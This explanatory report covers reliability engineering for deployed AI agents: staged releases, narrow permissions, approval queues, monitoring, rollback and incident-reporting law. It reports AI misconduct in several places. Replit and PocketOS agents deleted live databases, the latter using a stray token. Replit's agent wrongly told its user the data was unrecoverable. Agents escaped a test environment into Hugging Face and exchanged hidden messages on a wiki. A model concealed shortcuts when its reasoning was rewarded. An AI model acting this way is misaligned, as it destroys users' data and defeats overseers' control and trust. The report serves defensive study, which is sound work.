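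The postmortem may not explain every complaint. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, reported examining five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. He found that the assistant had invented facts on turns where adaptive thinking had given it no reasoning. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes.

Outside measurements of the decline vary in quality. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first, which fits the faults Anthropic described. Like any comparison over time, her analysis can't fully separate changes in the assistant from changes in the work it was given. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. By the formula above,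 it would take about 39,000 tasks per model to distinguish those two figures.

### Why the two companies needed different remedies

Both companies relied on standard evaluations that did not cover the behavior that went wrong, and both learned of the problem largely from users. Anthropic had no warning from its own testers about the deletion bug or the brevity instruction, and more evaluations would have helped in both cases. OpenAI's testers did warn it, but it overruled them, so it also needed a rule that let testers stop the launch.

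User feedback was misleading in OpenAI's A/B test, where people rewarded flattery, but Claude Code's users correctly reported a decline before Anthropic's evaluations showed it. This is possibly because programmers find out within hours whether code works, while someone who asks for personal advice may never learn that it was bad. User feedback may therefore be better evidence about coding than about advice.

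OpenAI identified its problem within three days because the flattery was easy to notice and everyone received it at once. Anthropic took weeks to separate its faults, which were scattered across sessions and settings. Gradual rollouts protect users, but overlapping rollouts can make such faults harder to separate unless the company records which version each user had.

### When a fix is urgent

Staged releases slow the spread of repairs as well as faults, so a company patching a security flaw may feel it can't wait. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, describes how skipping a stage can go wrong. On 5 December 2025, its engineers gradually released the main change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, and switched the tool off through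 a system that updates every server within seconds.

Switching off the tool exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older part of the network. About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed, and service returned after 25 minutes. A similar rapid update had caused a longer outage on 18 November, and the company had not finished building the safeguards it planned in response. These safeguards include gradual rollouts for settings as well as code, and software that falls back to a known good state when it reads a faulty file.

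The step that caused the outage was not urgent, because the testing tool had no effect on customers. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident about three minutes after the update. A five-minute trial on 1% of servers would probably have revealed the bug while affecting about 0.3% of traffic, if the monitoring had tracked those servers separately.

Even an urgent patch can usually wait for a short canary release. In the earlier example of an unpatched company facing a 1% daily chance of a $10 million attack, a day of testing added $100,000 in expected losses from an attack and saved only $60,000. A one-hour canary would add about $4,200 in expected losses, so it would be worthwhile even if it saved only $6,000, a tenth as much as the full day of testing. During the rush to patch in November 2026, many companies probably should have shortened the stages instead of skipping them.

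Rollback is also less useful for an urgent security fix, because returning to the old version reopens the flaw. The team therefore needs another fallback, such as switching off the vulnerable feature until a working patch is ready. It should test that switch in advance, since the Cloudflare outage began when engineers used an emergency off switch on a type of rule they had never tried it on.

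## Limiting the damage an agent's mistake can do

Tests and staged releases stop many faults, but some mistakes will still reach customers. An agent can also make mistakes that no release introduced, because it picks its words partly at random and customers' situations vary. Engineers therefore try to make mistakes less harmful as well as less frequent.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 they studied that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data. In 44 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database, or took a drastic step that a human process would normally have restricted.

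The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents as tests. Five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard identified in the incident report, and in at most 1% of runs without it. On a subset of the tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the mistake in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because each test puts the agent in a situation that has already caused harm. The results suggest that better models help, but removing the hazard helps far more.

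### Restricting what an agent can reach

Narrow permissions let an agent take only the actions its job needs. The airline assistant might be able to refund up to $500 to the card that paid for the ticket, but not to change the card or delete a booking. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted service account (a login used by software). Separate checks that the agent can't waive should enforce the restrictions. Keeping permissions narrow is much harder than granting broad access once, because someone has to work out what each task requires, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs stops halfway.

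Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or overwriting anything. The agent can still leak what it reads, and a person has to carry out its recommendations.

If the test and live systems are separate, an agent can experiment on a copy. The company has to pay for the copy and keep it up to date. It also has to choose between real customer data, which creates a privacy risk, and invented data, which may lack the unusual cases that cause problems.

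Separation fails if the test system contains a password for the live one. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers whose coding agents ran without approvals in such a setup. Two of the agents deleted tables from live databases. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so no harm resulted, but nothing in the setup would have protected an important table.

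Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for a December 2025 outage of Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times had reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon says the same thing could happen with any developer tool, and it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. Both explanations could be true, because an agent's bad decision does damage only if its permissions allow it.

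### Undoing mistakes and limiting their size

A system can make deletion reversible by hiding the data for a day or two before erasing it. Backups protect against more kinds of damage, but they have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. Restoring a backup also loses everything recorded since it was made, which is 12 hours of data on average if backups are daily. Both methods take up storage and keep data that a customer may have wanted gone.

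*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, users could not recover some or all of the data. Some other actions, such as leaking a password or sending an email, can't be undone at all. The main safeguard for those is confirmation, where the agent proposes the action and waits for a person to approve it.

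Spending and rate limits cap the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. If the airline normally pays 100 refunds an hour, at $200 each, it might set a limit of 200 refunds an hour. A fault that paid every refund ten times would then cost $40,000 an hour instead of $200,000. But the same limit would delay legitimate refunds when a storm cancels hundreds of flights. Limits can also cap the agent's own costs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counted 48 incidents in which coding agents caused direct financial loss, and found that agents doing infrastructure work took little account of cost.

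A fallback is what the system does when the model fails or its answer doesn't pass a check. The airline could pass conversations to clerks, but the assistant handles an average of about 570 conversations an hour, and five clerks who spend three minutes on each can handle only 100. The airline should decide in advance who gets a clerk first, such as passengers flying that day. It could also switch to another model, but the assistant's instructions may not work well with a model they haven't been tested with.

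### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had been building with it for nine days. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) distinguishes real harm from weaknesses that researchers only demonstrated, and it counts this incident, one of its 487 entries, as real data loss.

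Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. He had not realized that the development version of the application used the same database as the live one. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

The agent said it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. That is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can make up a plausible explanation afterwards, and this agent had been wrong about recovery. Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could be a cause. In their version, an agent fixes a bug during a code freeze, and running the project's tests erases the live records. Current models erased them in about half of the sessions. No records were lost in 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. The sequence of events differs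 from SaaStr's account, so the experiment supports the shared database as a cause but doesn't explain exactly what Replit's agent did.

Separate databases would have prevented the loss, as long as the agent had no password for the live one. So would read-only access to the live data. Requiring a user to confirm the agent's actions might also have prevented it. The models caused no harm in the replications where Wang and colleagues added confirmation, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. A real user would probably approve a routine test command.

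The other safeguards would only have reduced the loss. Restoring the data limited the damage, although Lemkin might not have tried if he had believed the agent's claim that it was impossible. A limit of 100 deleted records per session would have saved over 90% of the executives' records, but only if the database also applied the limit to commands that delete a whole table at once.

The code freeze did not work because it was only an instruction to the model. Wang and colleagues found that most of the harm still occurred when a rule was restated. Warning the model about the specific hazard, for example that the tests erase the live database, reduced harm for all five models, and for one of them reduced it to 2%. But anyone who knew enough to write that warning could have separated the databases instead.

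Replit has since separated them. Its agent can read a copy of the live data but can't modify the live database, and a customer who accidentally deletes a live database has seven days to ask Replit to restore it. Customers can also restore their live data to an earlier point, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on their plan, although Replit warns that this doesn't restore the application's code.

The agent can still delete live data in one way. When a user publishes an update, any tables or columns that the agent deleted from the development database are deleted from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so this safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

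### The PocketOS deletion

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, even though its test and live systems were separate. Jer Crane, who runs the company, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

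The agent found an access token, a password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, but the next morning rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

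In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours if a person requested them on its website, but it carried out deletions requested by a program immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, shows that another customer lost a volume this way on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the delay to requests from programs.

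| Safeguard | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | In place, but failed | In place, but failed |
| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented the loss | In place, but the token bypassed them |
| Narrow permissions | Would have prevented the loss | Would have prevented the loss |
| Confirmation by a person | Might have prevented it | Might have prevented it |
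| Delayed deletion | Might have reduced it | Would have reduced it to a short outage |
| Recoverable copies | Reduced it | Reduced it, but only after a long delay |

A confirmation prompt might not have helped in the PocketOS case, because the agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. To be useful, the prompt would have had to say that the volume held the live database. Developers also can't rely on any one barrier, because agents got out of their test environments in several incidents in 2026.

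### How unreliable agents reach users

Many companies deploy agents they don't fully trust by giving them little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Most of its results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in live or pilot use.

When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main challenge. However, core technical performance also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so fewer than 38% may have meant reliability.

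About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which leaves errors little chance to compound. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten without an error about 90% of the time. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out. Just over half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can spot errors more easily and suffer less from them.

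The interviewed teams also used several of the safeguards above. One agent investigated outages and wrote reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Another had the same permissions as the employee using it. Some agents could make changes, but only in an isolated environment where automatic checks ran before anything went live.

These practices are plausible reasons for the agents' success, but the study can't show that they caused it, because it has no comparable set of failed projects. Many respondents also came from the researchers' professional networks. The ten-step figure may already be out of date, at least for coding, where Zhong and colleagues describe sessions with hundreds of steps. They also report that most of the six major coding tools they examined either leave isolation off by default or offer to rerun a blocked command without it.

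### Human approval as a queue

If each of the airline's five clerks takes three minutes to check a proposed refund, together they can check 100 an hour. If the assistant proposes 120 an hour, the backlog grows by 20 every hour. After eight hours, 160 refunds are waiting, and the last passenger in line will wait more than an hour and a half.

The clerks could instead approve the extra 20 refunds without checking them. Suppose they catch nine out of ten wrong refunds when they do check. At 100 refunds an hour, one in ten wrong refunds gets through. At 120, the same number get through from the 100 they check, plus every wrong one among the other 20. A 20% rise in refunds therefore triples the number of wrong ones the airline pays.

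Queues also form when reviewers have enough time on average, because requests arrive unevenly. For one reviewer, with requests arriving at random and checks of varying length, a standard formula gives

average wait = (a / c) / (c − a)

where a is the number of requests per hour and c is the number the reviewer can check per hour. A clerk who can check 20 an hour keeps passengers waiting 3 minutes on average when 10 requests arrive per hour, 27 minutes when 18 arrive and 57 minutes when 19 arrive. Approval therefore needs spare capacity, which managers may be tempted to cut because it looks like idle time.

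People who face too many approval prompts often stop checking them, which is known as approval fatigue. A coding session can produce hundreds of prompts, and reviewing 300 at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents reported. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt might show a routine command that runs a script, but not what the script does. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval is harmless or how many mistakes careful reviewers catch.

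Asking for fewer approvals reduces both waiting and fatigue. If a quarter of proposed refunds are above $300 and clerks check only those, they review 30 proposals an hour instead of 120. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes some teams that have a second model rate each answer, then send the doubtful ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest. This works only if the ratings distinguish good answers from bad ones. When the queue is full, the safest rule is that the agent doesn't take an irreversible action without a person's approval.

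Another option is to let the agent work freely and have the user review the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. It asks for permission mainly when the agent tries to read something sensitive, because a leak can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary tools and interrupted the user less. However, YoloFS protects only files on the user's machine, so it could not have reversed the deletion at Railway. A tired user may also skim the final review.

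### Voting across repeated runs

A system can also run the agent several times and take the majority answer. Suppose the airline assistant is right 90% of the time about whether a passenger is owed a refund. If its errors are independent, a majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%.

The gain is much smaller if the assistant always gets certain cases wrong. Say it misreads one fare rule that applies to 5% of passengers, and its remaining errors are random:

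| Number of runs | All errors independent | Half of errors always repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 95% |

Voting can make results worse. If the assistant is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority vote over five independent answers is right only 32% of the time.

The reliability paper by Pan and colleagues cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Different models also share many errors.

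The airline could instead pay a refund automatically only when three runs agree, and send the rest to a clerk. With independent errors, about 27% of cases would go to a clerk, and 0.1% of the automatic decisions would be wrong. With the misread fare rule, the runs would agree on the wrong answer more often, so about 14% of cases would go to a clerk, and 5.8% of the automatic decisions would be wrong.

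Voting works best when answers are easy to compare, such as amounts or yes/no decisions, and when running the agent several times costs much less than a mistake would. The runs should only propose actions or work on separate copies of the data. In the Replit replication, about half of the sessions erased the live records. At that rate, if five runs shared a live database, the chance that at least one would erase it would be about 97%.

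## Detecting failures in use and recovering from them

Permissions and spending limits cap the damage from a mistake, but someone still has to notice it. A service can answer every request promptly and still give bad answers for weeks, as Claude did in 2025, so its operator has to monitor the quality of its answers as well as the servers.

### What to watch besides uptime

The most direct way to detect failures is to grade a random sample of real work. If the airline's clerks grade 200 of the assistant's conversations a day, they get a fair estimate of how often it fails, although the sample is small and the results come late.

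Requests with known answers are quicker to check, because software can mark the responses. They also help locate a fault. If the system starts getting them wrong, it or its documents have probably changed. If it still gets them right while complaints rise, the fault is more likely in a kind of request that they don't cover.

Retries and abandoned tasks are weaker evidence, but software can count them in every conversation. Suppose 8% of passengers normally ask for the same thing twice. At the assistant's rate of about 570 conversations an hour, a rise to 12% would mean about 68 repeats instead of 46, an increase that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 hours. However, a passenger who leaves halfway may already have the answer, and one who believes a false answer has no reason to ask again.

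Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking changes in the system's behavior, such as how often it declines to answer, staff override it or its tools fail. A fall in these rates can be as worrying as a rise. For example, if the airline assistant suddenly passes fewer doubtful cases to clerks, it may have started guessing.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Detectr, a Google system that uses a language model to read social media posts, support requests and forums. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services running.) Detectr discards irrelevant posts, groups similar complaints, drops the noisy groups and sends a report to the responsible team. Google credits it with alerting teams to many outages and sparing customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total,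 but the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Complaints are also a biased sample, because passengers are much less likely to complain about a refund that is too large than one that is too small.

### An alert rule based on the error budget

An alert can depend on how quickly failures use up the error budget:

burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ failure rate that the target allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly as long as it should. Suppose the airline wants 99% of conversations to be free of serious errors over 30 days. It has about 411,000 conversations in that time, so it may get 4,110 wrong. It could then adopt two rules:

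- Wake the engineer on duty if one hour's failures use 2% of the budget. That is about 82 failures in 570 conversations, a burn rate of 14.4, which would exhaust the budget in 50 hours.
- Open an investigation on the next working day if three days' failures use 20% of the budget. That is about 820 failures in 41,000 conversations, a burn rate of 2.

The hourly rule needs a signal from every conversation, such as server errors or failed automatic checks. The clerks grade about eight conversations an hour, so even at a burn rate of 14.4 they would typically see only one bad answer an hour.

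Their sample is large enough for the three-day rule. If the assistant normally fails in 0.5% of conversations, the clerks should find about three failures in 600 conversations. At a burn rate of 2, they should find about 12. An alert set at eight or more failures would catch that rise about 91% of the time. If the airline checked every three days, it would get a false alarm about once every eight months.

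Some failures are too serious for a budget. One leaked passport should wake the engineer however well the month has gone.

### An incident from the first sign to the postmortem

Suppose the airline updates its assistant at 9:00 a.m., and the new version miscalculates one in five refunds for tickets bought partly with vouchers. By 11:00, two clerks have overridden such refunds, and passengers have mentioned vouchers in several complaints.

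The engineer on duty first judges how serious the problem could be, before looking for its cause. About 17 passengers an hour ask for voucher refunds, worth $200 each, so the airline could be mishandling up to $3,400 an hour. That is serious, but switching off the whole assistant would overwhelm the clerks.

To stop the spread, the engineer sends only voucher refunds to the clerks. The engineer also freezes other releases so that the system doesn't change during the investigation, saves the affected conversations with the exact version and settings, and then rolls back to the previous day's version.

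Rolling back a change doesn't always fix the failure it caused. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes an outage at Meta in December 2024, when a configuration change disrupted the routing of network traffic in every region. Reversing the change did not restore service, because the routing was already inconsistent. Staff halted AI training, blocked new releases, switched off the software that repairs the network automatically, and cut and restored power in data centers. Full recovery took several days.

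While the old version is running, the airline's engineers can look for the cause by replaying the saved conversations on both versions. They then have to check that the repair works. An unrepaired assistant would get 14 voucher refunds right in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 correct refunds in a row are good evidence that it does. If the fault had affected one refund in 100, they would need about 300 correct refunds in a row. The airline also has to recheck every voucher refund since 9:00 and pay what it owes, because a rollback doesn't correct past refunds.

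The postmortem should give each preventive measure an owner and a deadline, because teams easily lose interest once the service is working. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines* (Kolesnikov, 2025) reports that the online fashion retailer Zalando keeps an incident open until engineering leaders agree that the preventive work has made enough progress and sign the postmortem.

### Why AI incidents are harder to close

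An engineer who repeats a failed request may learn little from a correct answer, because the original failure may have depended on chance, server load or a document that has since changed. Pan and colleagues therefore want logs that link each task to the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the tools it used, any change to its memory and any human intervention. A company can protect sensitive parts of the logs as long as engineers can still reconstruct what happened.

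Several faults may also be active at once, as in both of Claude's periods of decline. If three faults each cause 30 complaints a day, repairing one leaves 60, and the team may wrongly conclude that its repair failed. Grouping complaints by version, hardware and feature makes it easier to see that one group has disappeared.

A fix to the assistant's instructions can change answers that were fine, so it needs the same tests as any other release. Where possible, correcting the refund calculation in ordinary code is safer because the effects are easier to trace.

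Restoring an earlier version of the software may not fix an agent with a lasting memory. If the faulty version saved a note that voucher tickets are not refundable, the restored version may read the note and repeat the mistake. Engineers have to find and delete such notes as well as replace the software.

Rollback also gets riskier as AI speeds up development. If engineers have released 30 other changes since the faulty one, returning to the old version removes all of them, possibly including security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switches that disable a single feature, and AI-written patches that repair the fault without undoing other changes. But every switch adds combinations to test, and OpenAI's Codex team removed more than 60 switches in 2025.

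### Turning failure reports into fewer failures

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS, to learn from failures. They record each failure with its severity and the version involved, find the cause, make a correction, and compare the failure rate before and after. For an AI system, Pan and colleagues count retraining, new policies and tighter permissions as corrections.

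The comparison needs a measure of use. The number of reports that a company receives is

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

Suppose the airline receives 40 reports of wrong refunds in January and 60 in February. If conversations doubled from 400,000 to 800,000, reports per conversation fell by a quarter. If the airline also added a "report a problem" button that tripled the share of failures that passengers report, the true failure rate fell by three quarters. It is impossible to tell from the reports alone whether the assistant is improving or getting worse, so the clerks' random sample is a better guide to the trend.

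The California self-driving tests from 2017 to 2019 show how far counts and rates can diverge. Pan and colleagues calculated both for the occasions when cars dropped out of autonomous mode:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, possibly chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, possibly chance |

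Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove about 98,000 miles, and its rate was seven times Waymo's. The falling rates at Cruise and Pony AI don't prove that their cars became safer, because easier routes could also lower the rate, and the count misses any dangerous moment in which the car stayed in autonomous mode.

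Public collections of AI agent incidents don't include data on how much the agents were used, so Pan and colleagues consider them useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates.

A company can still look for patterns in its own incidents. Zalando had thousands of postmortems that each took 15 to 20 minutes to read properly, so it used language models to summarize them and identify recurring causes. It found that incidents involving Amazon's S3 storage service consistently came from configuration mistakes. Zalando then introduced automatic checks on configuration changes, which Kolesnikov credits with preventing 25% of later incidents in its data storage systems.

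The models also identified the wrong technology as a cause. For example, they might list S3 just because a postmortem mentioned it. This error persisted in about 10% of cases even with Claude Sonnet 4. Staff checked every result during development and later a random 10% to 20% of the summaries.

### Using AI to diagnose and repair services

Google and Meta also use AI during incidents. When an alert goes off at Google, one system spends about two minutes gathering recent changes, similar past incidents and possible causes for the engineer on duty. Another suggests a single likely cause and ways to check it. In a controlled comparison, Google found that this second system reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%.

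Google reports a larger reduction, about 44%, for dashboards that assemble the evidence relevant to each incident. This figure covers only incidents the dashboards support, which may be easier to diagnose, and the paper doesn't describe a controlled comparison for it.

An agent called AI Operator also chooses and carries out repairs. It acts alone on minor incidents and needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If the alert doesn't clear, it investigates again, and if it can't find the cause, it hands its notes to a person. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Google's paper gives no success rate.

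At Meta, an investigation agent gathers evidence and proposes causes, and an engineer usually decides what to do. Mitra reports that the median time from detection to control fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8 hours in the year after Meta began building the system. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the agent. Meta hopes to bring the median below 30 minutes in 2027.

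The agent's top hypothesis was correct about 40% of the time and matched a human expert's about 80% of the time. If both figures describe the same incidents, the experts' top hypothesis was right at most about 60% of the time. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of the agent's accuracy, especially since Meta based the agent's methods on those of its own experts.

Both companies limit what their agents can do. Google's agents have their own restricted identities and can't change live systems directly. They send each proposed repair to a separate control program, which simulates the action, checks that it addresses an open incident and, if the risk looks high, asks a person to decide. Engineers can pause every agent at once. Meta is starting to let its agent make low-risk, reversible changes, but only during business hours and with human oversight.

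These limits matter because an automatic repair can spread a failure. Suppose four groups of servers each run at 70% of capacity, and an agent removes one group that looks faulty. The other three rise to 93% and slow down, so a second group now looks faulty. If the agent removes that one too, the last two will need to run at 140%. Google's control program checks for spare capacity before it takes servers out of use, to prevent this. In Meta's 2024 outage, people had to switch off the automatic repair software to avoid further damage.

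An agent can also misread good evidence. Mitra says the design of Meta's system rules out invented data, because the model can get measurements only from real sources and must cite a source for every conclusion. That should prevent made-up measurements, but requiring citations doesn't stop a model from drawing false conclusions from genuine documents, as Zalando's models did.

Google acknowledges that attackers may plant instructions in the logs an agent reads. A repair agent may also be unavailable during an outage if it depends on the service that has failed, so a company needs a way to make repairs without it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the system's growth, and want engineers to design safeguards instead. Yet AI Operator hands people the incidents it can't solve, which are likely to be the hardest.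 Engineers who rarely repair anything themselves will probably need regular drills to handle them.

### Legal duties to report incidents

The European Union and California require some AI companies to report serious incidents:

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
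| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 15 days in most cases, as adopted in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53, emergencies | The same developers | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

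Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories more specific deadlines, including five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

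It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 applies yet. The duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement applies to chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in chapter IX, so the reporting duty may already formally apply. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

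California's law sets a high threshold for mandatory reporting. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition.

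Two incidents in 2026 exposed gaps in these rules. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws may not have required a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be. EU law has an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how it applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems.

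In the other incident, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to exchange messages for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which declined to say when it received the report. TNW notes that unintended behavior with no demonstrated harm has no obvious reporting deadline. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

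OpenAI has created a voluntary process for reporting some of these cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. But because the process is voluntary, the company decides what to disclose.

### Whether the law covers widespread minor failures

Most widespread but individually minor failures probably fall outside both laws. If a fault cost 100 million people $5 each, the $500 million total would fall below California's billion-dollar threshold. Even a larger total might not count, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) ties catastrophic risk to particular conduct, such as a model evading control or doing something that would be theft if a person did it. An accidental miscalculation is neither of these.

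EU law is somewhat broader. Draft guidance lists misclassifications, downtime and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But a malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Claude's 2025 serving faults reached many users but probably caused none of these harms. The flattering GPT-4o update might have qualified if it had led, even indirectly, to serious harm to someone's health.

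The definition also includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, whether or not the harm is serious. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected a million applicants could qualify even if each person lost only one interview.

Requiring an urgent report for every minor fault would overwhelm regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering more kinds of incident where the reporting burden is light, and letting companies report periodically and combine similar cases. For minor failures, a periodic report could give the number of graded answers, the share that were wrong and the total number of requests. California's emergency office must already publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information on critical safety incidents, but without usage figures, the summary can't show whether such incidents are becoming more or less likely per request.

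## Which failures ordinary engineering can and cannot prevent

Staged releases, rollbacks and incident reports are all organized forms of trial and error. Engineers make a change, watch for failures, fix the cause and try again. This approach has made aircraft and websites very reliable, but it depends on four assumptions. Each assumption has failed in at least one of the incidents or experiments described so far, and in each case an ordinary remedy was available.

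| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | Example of it failing | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can see the failure | Error budgets, canary releases, postmortems | Claude's bad answers in 2025 were scattered among good ones for weeks | Grading a random sample |
| Tests resemble use | The rule of three, offline evaluation | Claude Code's deletion bug needed an hour of idle time | A test of that condition |
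| Early failures are survivable | Canary releases, rollback | The PocketOS agent seemed to delete the backups too | Delayed deletion |
| The system doesn't adapt to the test | All evaluation and monitoring | In a Google training run whose reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | Keeping the reasoning out of the reward |

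Researchers disagree about whether remedies like these will still work for AI that is much more capable than today's.

### Steinhardt's four reasons for extra precautions

Steinhardt's 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* gives four reasons why highly capable AI may be harder to control than other engineered systems.

An agent has so many possible actions that people may fail to foresee how it will pursue a goal. An agent that chooses among 100 commands at each of 20 steps can act in 10^40 different ways, and no test set covers a meaningful share of them. Testing on a random sample of real tasks can still put an upper bound on the likely failure rate, by the rule of three, provided that future tasks resemble the sample. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible actions, so that number matters most when conditions change or when a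 failure would be so harmful that no practical sample is large enough. Narrow permissions also help, because an agent with no command for deleting a database can't delete one unless it finds a way around its permissions.

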